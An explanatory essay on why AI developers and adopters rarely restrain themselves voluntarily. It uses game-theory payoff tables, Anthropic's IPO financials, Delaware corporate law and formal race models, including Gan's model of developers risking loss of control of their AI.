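# Competitive pressure in AI: why developers and adopters rarely give up revenue or efficiency gains voluntarily

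## The argument and the economic ideas behind it

Competitive pressure is how much a firm's prospects worsen when it holds back and its rivals do not. In artificial intelligence (AI), it affects both developers and adopters. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and sell advanced AI models. Adopters, such as car makers, law firms and call-centre operators, use AI in their own production, services or communications. Managers and engineers in both groups often say they would prefer more caution, but few of their companies accept lower revenue or higher costs to get it. A common explanation is that competition leaves any firm that does so worse off.

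The claim is that competing firms are unlikely to restrain themselves voluntarily. Restraint means giving up revenue, speed or cost savings from AI to lower a risk or harm. It is voluntary if no law, court or enforceable contract requires it and the firm expects to earn less as a result. If a developer delays a faulty model because it expects to lose more money from angry customers than from the delay, it has given nothing up. "Unlikely" refers to both how often firms restrain themselves and how much they give up. The claim would be refuted if many firms gave up a large share of their revenue for years while their rivals carried on, but not if one company turned down one lucrative product.

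The claim does not depend on managers being greedy. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mostly assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not find this plausible. They use the assumption as a worst case, since companies' other motives usually push them towards caution. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so.

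Firms can show restraint in four ways, and each means giving up something different. A developer can slow its capability research, training the next model later or with less computing power, and so risk its position in every market that model would have opened. It can finish a system and withhold it, giving up the revenue from that product but keeping the know-how. It can invest more in safety, which Askell and colleagues say involves testing, data curation, research on social effects and lost performance, as when a car maker caps the speed of a self-driving car. An adopter can automate less, keeping people in work that a model could do more cheaply. Firms often do one of these while refusing another, so a developer with a large safety team may still train its next model as fast as it can.

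### Three terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others rather than on the firm. Askell and colleagues use car brakes as an example. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible fault in the brake calipers. The owner of a faulty car can sue the maker or switch brands. But a pedestrian the car might hit had no say in the purchase, and buyers will usually pay less to protect strangers than to protect themselves, so the maker has too little reason to spend on pedestrian safety.

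Business stealing occurs when a firm gains only by taking customers or market position from another. If two bakeries serve the same street and one starts opening at six instead of seven, it takes the early customers. The other soon opens at six too, and both now pay an extra hour's wages to sell about as much bread as before.

Competition between firms often benefits the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is bad for the companies in it but mostly good for their customers. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders make a similar case for their own industry, crediting competition with driving progress and giving people choice. Competition becomes harmful when firms compete by cutting something that protects outsiders.

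A dominant strategy is the best choice for a firm whatever its rivals do. Standing up at a concert is an example, because it gives a better view if everyone else sits and is the only way to see if everyone else stands. So everybody stands, and nobody sees better than when everyone was sitting.

### Two games with different answers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the situation. In both, developers A and B each decide whether to restrain or to race. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and a higher number is a better outcome for that firm. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

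| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

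The assurance game, which game theorists also call the stag hunt, differs only in the top-left cell and in what a lone racer earns:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by restraining if B restrains, but still does best by racing if B races. Neither choice is dominant, so A's decision depends on what A expects B to do.

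Suppose the two chief executives meet and each promises restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, B is better off racing even if it believes A's promise, because it gets 4 from exploiting A's restraint and 3 from matching it. A has the same reason to break its own promise. In the assurance game, B gets 4 from matching A's restraint and only 3 from exploiting it, so each side has a reason to keep its promise if it believes the other's.

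Suppose A assigns probability *p* to B restraining. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is therefore worth exactly 1 more, however much A trusts B. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Talking can solve the assurance game by raising *p* above that level. It may still fail, because a firm that intends to race also earns more if its rival restrains (3 instead of 2) and so has a motive to make the same promise, which means a wary rival will want evidence as well.

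People who follow the AI industry usually describe competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the label in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reporting on a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the dilemma for rival economies, defining each side's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Under this definition, a side that pauses while the other continues always loses security. The formula could hardly give any other result, because it has no term for the damage from an accident.

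Others include the risk of an accident in the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, hold that the race between states is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In *Against racing to AGI*, also mainly about states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. They then cut the payoff for joint racing to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But with these payoffs, racing ties with restraint against a restrained opponent and still beats it, 1 to 0, against a racing one, so a player with any doubt about the other side would race. The payoff for racing alone would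 have to fall below 3 for the game to become one of assurance.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that either view can hold in a formal model of two profit-seeking firms. Only racing is stable when the shared risk of disaster is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. The most important factor seems to be how much of the harm falls on the firm that causes it, so the same two firms can face different games over different risks. If a model helps criminals to defraud strangers, the developer bears little of the loss, and the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. If a disaster would also end the developer's own business, the payoff to racing while the other firm holds back is lower, and the situation is closer to an assurance game.

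### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms the argument is short:

1. Restraint costs the firm that practises it.
2. Much of the benefit of restraint goes to others.
3. Rivals will not match it.
4. Promises to restrain do not bind.
5. Voluntary restraint will therefore be rare and small.

Even a monopolist would restrain itself too little if it bore the losses while others got the benefit. Competition makes this worse because a firm that holds back loses customers to firms that don't, and its sacrifice helps the public less because another firm sells the risky product anyway. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, applied this reasoning to countries in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) presents Bessent's remark alongside pleas from AI researchers for someone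 to impose restraint on the whole field.

Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma could escape it by signing an enforceable contract, which would raise their payoffs from 2 each to 3 each. However, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter American developers from working together on safety even where the benefit is demonstrable. One of Felstead's specific concerns is agreements among competitors to limit output, and a joint slowdown could amount to such an agreement.

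The argument concludes that voluntary sacrifices are rare and small, not that they never happen, because some safety spending pays for itself. A firm will keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves at least a dollar in lawsuits, lost customers or fines. The argument concerns spending or delay beyond that point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) divides a plan for slower progress in much the same way. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to take one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access to its work that an employee has. The plan left limits on the rate of progress itself to coordination among companies and governments, which Amodei said would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

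Each premise can be at least partly false. Developers may lose little by holding back if arriving first is worth little. Askell and colleagues concede that companies entering a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages may outweigh those of going first. They say their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the belief that rivals will race can be self-fulfilling, because one side's racing gives the other a reason to race.

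Repeated competition can also partly substitute for a contract. Developers compete with each other on one model after another, and a firm that expects retaliation next year has less to gain from cutting corners this year. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. But firms can only retaliate against violations they detect, and Askell and colleagues admit that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly.

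### OpenAI's charter and the five factors

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The charter addresses competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the late stages of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

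The pledge makes sense in terms of the games, because a leader that expects help from its nearest pursuer has less reason to hurry. But OpenAI reserved the right to judge which projects were safety-conscious, left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave outsiders no way to enforce the promise. The same charter also gave OpenAI a reason to race, since it insisted on staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the pledge as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, sets out the company's working principles without any promise to stop competing. He expects instead that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further.

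Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI at the time, put the worry in economic terms in 2019. They argued that customers, liability law and regulation, which ordinarily lead companies to make safe products, have a weaker effect in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, developers themselves struggle to measure it, much of the harm falls on third parties, and good rules are hard to write. Competition then makes speed more valuable. A company that cuts safety work to go faster improves its position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut too. In the extreme case, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies have not raced to the bottom is that regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum level of safety.

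The paper's condition for cooperation generalises the algebra above. A company cooperates, meaning that it keeps up an acceptable level of safety investment, if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating, *a* its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. Five factors that help solve such problems follow directly, one for each letter. The examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper.

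| Factor | Change in the condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | EU rules required lead-free solder, so firms that complied had little to lose from one that did not |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they fit few devices |
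| Shared downside | *d* falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

More trust can tip the assurance game, but with the payoffs given earlier it does nothing for the prisoner's dilemma, where racing leads by 1 at every *p*. There the payoffs have to change. If a regulator fines any firm that races 2 points, racing alone yields 2 instead of 4 and joint racing yields 0. Restraint then becomes dominant, by 3 to 2 against a restrained rival and by 1 to 0 against a racing one. Such a fine is a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing firm at once, and the firms that obey it are no longer restraining themselves voluntarily.

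## What a developer loses by holding back

The argument's first premise is that a firm loses something by holding back. For developers, the best evidence of how much comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts, contracts and business risks before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

Anthropic's revenue in the three months to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Even so, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blames $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations. By early November it had also signed purchase commitments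 and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and spread over about two decades. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI discloses less because its shares do not yet trade publicly. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled to a full year, was $25 billion in February, according to Fortune (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report in The Information that put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the same quarter and more than twice that in the next.

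Google can absorb a loss on AI more easily than either company, because its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. Google also rents computing power to its rivals, including Anthropic, which has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. If Google held back its own models and customers moved to Anthropic's Claude, Google could recover part of the loss as Anthropic's supplier.

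### How delay costs money

A developer cannot sell a model it has not released, and new models bring in most of the revenue. At Anthropic, more than 80% of revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). A six-month delay would still cost far less than 80% of revenue, because many customers move existing work to the newest model and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. The larger risk is to growth. Rijo reports that customers who were already with Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much, presumably in part because newer models can do more of their work.

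Customers can also leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than Anthropic sold in that quarter. In August, some customers were already switching from Anthropic's most powerful model to cheaper alternatives, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026).

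Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how much revenue a developer loses by falling behind. Its revenue grew 47%, after growing 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. Other causes are possible, since demand may dip in the summer and no company can keep more than doubling its sales every three months. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June, also reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on June 12, which would have hurt sales. But even if model quality explains the whole slowdown, Anthropic still added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue while it was behind.

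Anthropic owes much of the money for its chips and data centres whether or not it releases a model, which makes revenue lost to a delay more dangerous. The $70 billion due within a year comes to $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic tells investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also warns that missing some obligations could put it in default on others and threaten its access to computing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

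Anthropic does have a financial cushion. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the share sale, nearly twice the payments due in the next year. Some of its contracts are also flexible. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed a contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month. At the time, either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital.

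Holding back could drive staff away or help a developer keep them. Developers pay researchers partly in shares, so a fall in the share price cuts researchers' pay, and people who want to work on the most capable models may move to whichever company has them. But a developer can also lose people by caring too little about safety. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually left to join Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. Amodei has said that Anthropic's founders believed in making models bigger but thought that size alone would not give a model good values. By mid-2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI.

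### What investors reward and punish

A developer that holds back while raising money can lose more from investors' reaction than from lost sales. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If investors had paid 10% less for the same shares, Anthropic would have raised $8.1 billion less.

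There were reasons to expect investors to value a developer less for holding back. AI stocks fell in September after the heads of the leading developers called for a slowdown, and Connor Martin, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. In June, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to consider humanity as well as shareholders might put some investors off.

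Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress about ten weeks before the company's IPO. Its shares still sold above the proposed price range, and they closed 17% above the IPO price on their first day, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently tolerate a chief executive who argues for an industry-wide slowdown.

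This is much weaker evidence of how investors would treat a company that slowed down alone, because Anthropic did not offer to do so. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, as ruling out slower development unless the rest of the industry joins in. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI. Mills reports that Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and admits to them that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of how likely managers think each risk is. But shareholders can learn from them what to expect, and these shareholders bought into a company that intends to stay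 at the front of the field.

Investors have been less forgiving of disappointing growth. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation after reports that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disputed that demand was weak, describing a "vertical wall of demand". But Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors trading privately held shares were less keen on OpenAI's. A developer that chose to grow more slowly for the sake of safety would show its shareholders much the same figures as one that had missed its targets.

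### A three-month delay in figures

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that before approving a launch, a board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of that exercise.

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready on the first day of a quarter and holds it back for three months, while its rivals release theirs on time. Without the delay, assume that quarterly revenue would rise by $5.4 billion, as it did in the third quarter, from $17.0 billion to $22.4 billion. Let *g* be the share of that increase that depends on the new model, and *s* the share of existing spending that customers move to rivals for the whole quarter. The lost revenue, in billions of dollars, is then

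5.4 × *g* + 17.0 × *s*

| Case | *g* | *s* | Revenue lost | Share of expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers wait | 25% | 0% | $1.4 billion | 6% |
| Some switch | 50% | 10% | $4.4 billion | 20% |
| Many switch | 100% | 25% | $9.6 billion | 43% |

The values of *g* and *s* are guesses. The last row seems too pessimistic for a delay of this length, since Anthropic's sales grew strongly in the third quarter even though its models had lost ground to competitors. However, Anthropic was still releasing models then.

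Most of the lost revenue would also be lost profit. According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. It would save at most about 15 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, and less if it had already paid for the computing capacity. In the middle case, the delay would cost about $3.7 billion after that saving. The company could afford this, since it has about 30 times as much cash on hand. But its managers would have to explain a very bad quarter, because the cost is more than six times the third-quarter operating loss.

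The loss ends with the quarter if customers come back once the model is out. But if the 10% who left in the middle case stay away for another year, Anthropic loses a further $6.8 billion.

### What the law requires of directors

US company law gives directors more freedom to hold back than they sometimes suggest when they say they must put shareholders first. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic and Alphabet are, owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty, which means they must inform themselves before deciding and must not favour their own interests. If they meet both duties, courts normally apply the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision that has some rational business purpose. A board that delays a model because it fears lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation can easily meet that standard, even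 if the delay turns out to cost money.

An ordinary company's directors have less freedom to give up shareholders' money openly for the good of others. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that the founders of the classified-ads website Craigslist had adopted to protect its community-minded culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit company may not adopt a policy whose admitted aim is not to maximise the company's value for shareholders.

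Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's board could therefore delay a model for humanity's sake without having to invent a commercial reason. OpenAI's operating company has had the same legal form since 2025, while Alphabet is an ordinary corporation.

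The law allows this kind of restraint but does not require it. Delaware's statute sets no weights for the three interests. It protects any balancing decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that believed the world would be safer with its own company in the lead could decide to race and still satisfy the same duty. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

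Anthropic's ownership structure also shields its managers from shareholders who want the company to move faster. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that together with employees they can overrule the trust. But outside shareholders who want more caution also have little power. Sharma points out that to enforce the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout any lawsuit. The founders and trustees therefore decide whether to hold back, and neither the law nor the stock market can easily force their decision.

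### Why the loss may be smaller than it looks

PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. A three-month delay could therefore use up a quarter to a half of a developer's lead, but a rival that gets ahead during the delay may not stay there long. A customer that has built its software around Claude would have to test and adapt it all again if it switched, so it may prefer to wait for the next Claude model.

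Other customers already buy from several developers and can redirect their spending within hours. A developer that delays loses more revenue from these customers during the delay, because they will move at once to a better model. But they can return just as quickly once the developer catches up. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic has been trying to sign large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. The more customers sign, the less a short delay will cost the company.

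Followers can also earn a great deal. Anthropic started later than OpenAI and was the smaller company until recently. Its quarterly revenue in late 2025 was less than a tenth of what it is now, but it has since overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI was still worth $852 billion at its last reported valuation, despite missing targets. However, both companies were trying as hard as they could to get ahead. A company that settled for second place might find it harder to attract investors and researchers.

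Slower research might even raise profits for a while. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Anthropic cannot sell what it lacks the computing power to run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, about four times what it spent on serving customers. Moving a tenth of the research budget to customers would have increased spending on serving them by 40%. If customers had bought all the extra capacity at the same prices, revenue would have risen by about $6.6 billion, though prices would probably have fallen, making the gain smaller. Alternatively, Anthropic could have rented less of the expensive short-term computing that helped push it into a loss.

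If Anthropic held back, it would lose revenue later, when its next model was late or weaker than its rivals' models. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models released in the past six months, so it could not rely on its existing ones for long.

### Which restraint is cheap

How much a developer loses depends most on whether it catches up. The estimates here use the same expected growth of $5.4 billion a quarter, and assume that all of it depends on new models and that no existing customers leave. A three-month delay followed by a full recovery costs $5.4 billion. A developer that stays three months behind its planned path loses that amount every quarter, or $21.6 billion a year. If it instead slows its research so much that revenue grows only half as fast, the gap widens each quarter. It loses $27 billion in the first year and about $70 billion in the second, before counting any savings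 on computing.

A single short delay costs little for a developer with plenty of cash, especially if it continues its research in the meantime. Keeping one model from general sale also costs little while existing models continue to sell. Anthropic limited a powerful new model to selected partners in the spring of 2026, when Fortune reported that the company's revenue run rate had reached $30 billion. Refusing a particular product or customer costs little if the rest of the business is unaffected, but the refusal may hurt other sales. Anthropic tells investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

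Holding back costs a developer the most when it trains new models more slowly than its rivals year after year. A developer can recover from one late release, but a persistently slower pace reduces the revenue it needs to pay for computing contracts it signed years earlier, and lowers the price it gets for its shares whenever it has to raise more money. The losses are greatest for a company that depends on AI sales and has large payments coming due. Google has advertising income, so it could keep up a slower pace for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI.

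## Why competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose

Economists have modeled how much faster developers go when others share the benefits of restraint, and how rivals respond when one developer slows down. In most of these models, a few firms choose their speed or their safety effort, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice.

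### When safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each of *n* competitors chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that competitor wins. Each competitor's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The competitor with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and a disaster leaves every competitor with nothing.

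Suppose that A's capability is 0.8 and B's is 0.5, that both know this, and that only the winner gets anything. Without a rival, A would choose a safety level of 1. But B can cut its own safety to 0, which gives it a score of 0.5, and A then has to lower its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 70%. If A's capability lead were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the chance would be 95%.

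The race is less dangerous if the loser also gains from a safe outcome. Suppose B gets half the value of the prize when A wins safely. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can win only by going below 0.3. That would give B at most a 30% chance of the whole prize, which is worth no more than the 60% chance of half that it gets by letting A win. B therefore has no reason to undercut A, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

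Extra competitors make the race closer. Suppose that only the winner gains and that μ, which measures how much differences in ability matter relative to cutting corners, is 1. With *n* firms, the average gap in ability between the two most capable is then 1/(*n* + 1). The average chance of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67% with two firms and 83% with five. A higher μ lowers the chance of disaster because cutting corners then matters less.

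### The price of a month's delay

The size of the problem depends on how much danger a delay removes and how much the developer loses by delaying. Gan (2026) quantifies both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers advance from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Any of them may lose control of its AI along the way, which would destroy the value of all three companies.

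Gan measures this danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Delay exposes the world to each generation of models for longer, but it also gives safety research more time. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds, so slower development is safer overall.

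The model needs five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of developers | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate, the share of a payoff's value lost by waiting a month for it | 0.25% |
| κ (kappa) | Value of a head start: each month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^κ | 0.075 |
| π (pi) | Share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |
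| *V* | Fall in cumulative hazard if all developers take one month longer | Depends on their speed |

Now suppose that the developers are level and one of them considers taking a month longer.

1. Each developer causes an equal share of the danger, so its delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only *V*/*N*.
2. Its payoff comes a month later, which costs it a fraction *r*.
3. Its chance of winning the prize, which was 1/*N*, falls by about κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). As a fraction of everything the developer expects to gain, this costs it κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
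4. The delay is worthwhile if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the developer's condition for accepting the delay:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the developers take the extra month together. The hazard falls by the full *V*, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the only downside is the delay. The condition for taking the extra month is then *V* ≥ *r*.

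In the main case, each developer keeps a business worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets a further 3. A developer with a one-in-three chance of winning therefore has an expected value of 2 without a catastrophe. If it alone takes a month longer, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers that expected value by about 0.05, or 2.5%. Waiting reduces it by another 0.25%. Since the developer's own delay removes only a third of *V*, *V* must be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for the delay to be worthwhile to it. Under a rule that applies to all developers, *V* only has to be at least 0.25%.

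If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25%, the three developers would jointly accept a month's delay that raised it to 25.1%. Acting separately, each would refuse unless a month's delay by all of them raised it to about 27%, a relative increase of 8.3%. Business stealing accounts for 7.5 points of that increase, because each developer fears losing the prize to a rival. Another 0.5 points arise because each counts only a third of the danger it causes, and the last 0.25 compensates for the wait itself.

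Gan calculates how long the developers would take and how much risk they would run:

| Case | Share of computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

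The common rule in this model is close to a complete stop. Milder limits achieve little because computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that halves its research share from 50% to 25% finishes only four months later. Gan chooses the rule to maximise the developers' joint payoff, which excludes what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would lose by waiting for better AI.

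### How much depends on the inputs

Gan assumed most of these inputs. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing into research, then chose κ so that they would. The model therefore gives no evidence that real developers race at this speed, but it does show what would explain such a race. If developers were driven only by impatience and indifference to others' losses, they would stop racing once *V* reached 0.75%. In the main case they still race at 8.3%, so the prize has to provide the rest of the incentive to race.

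If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, racing developers require a *V* of 1.7%. That is about seven times what a common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the 75% case. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the 75% case.

Part of that change comes from how Gan fits the model. When the danger is lower, developers need less encouragement to race, so Gan lowers κ to keep them at the same speed. By Gan's formula, κ falls from 0.075 in the main case to about 0.01, so a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only about 1.12 instead of 2.5. If κ stayed at 0.075, the lower danger would make developers race harder. They would put the maximum of 95% of their computing into research, and the risk would be just under 30%.

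How much of the extra risk from racing is due to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. In the 75% case, making the prize independent of speed first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Making the same change after each developer already counts all the danger it causes closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, compared with 44% in the 25% case. Business stealing and indifference to others' losses reinforce each other, so neither alone explains a race this fast.

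Gan's model leaves out a commercial reason to slow down. Its developers earn nothing from serving customers while they race, whereas Anthropic could probably have raised its revenue in 2026 by moving computing from research to customers. This omission also affects the model's predictions about safety spending. In the model, if every developer has to put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, they take computing from customers and raise their research share from 50% to 75%, so the risk falls only to 54%. Real developers would lose sales by doing this, so they would probably do less of it.

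### What one developer achieves alone

If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% and the others remain free to choose, Gan finds that the others cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer's own cut in research, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

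The restrained developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Gan's formulas also give each developer's expected payoff, measured here in multiples of the business it keeps without the prize:

| Situation | Payoff to each developer that restrains | Payoff to each developer that races |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | | 0.48 |
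| One restrains, two race | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| Two restrain, one races | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| All three restrain | 1.59 | |

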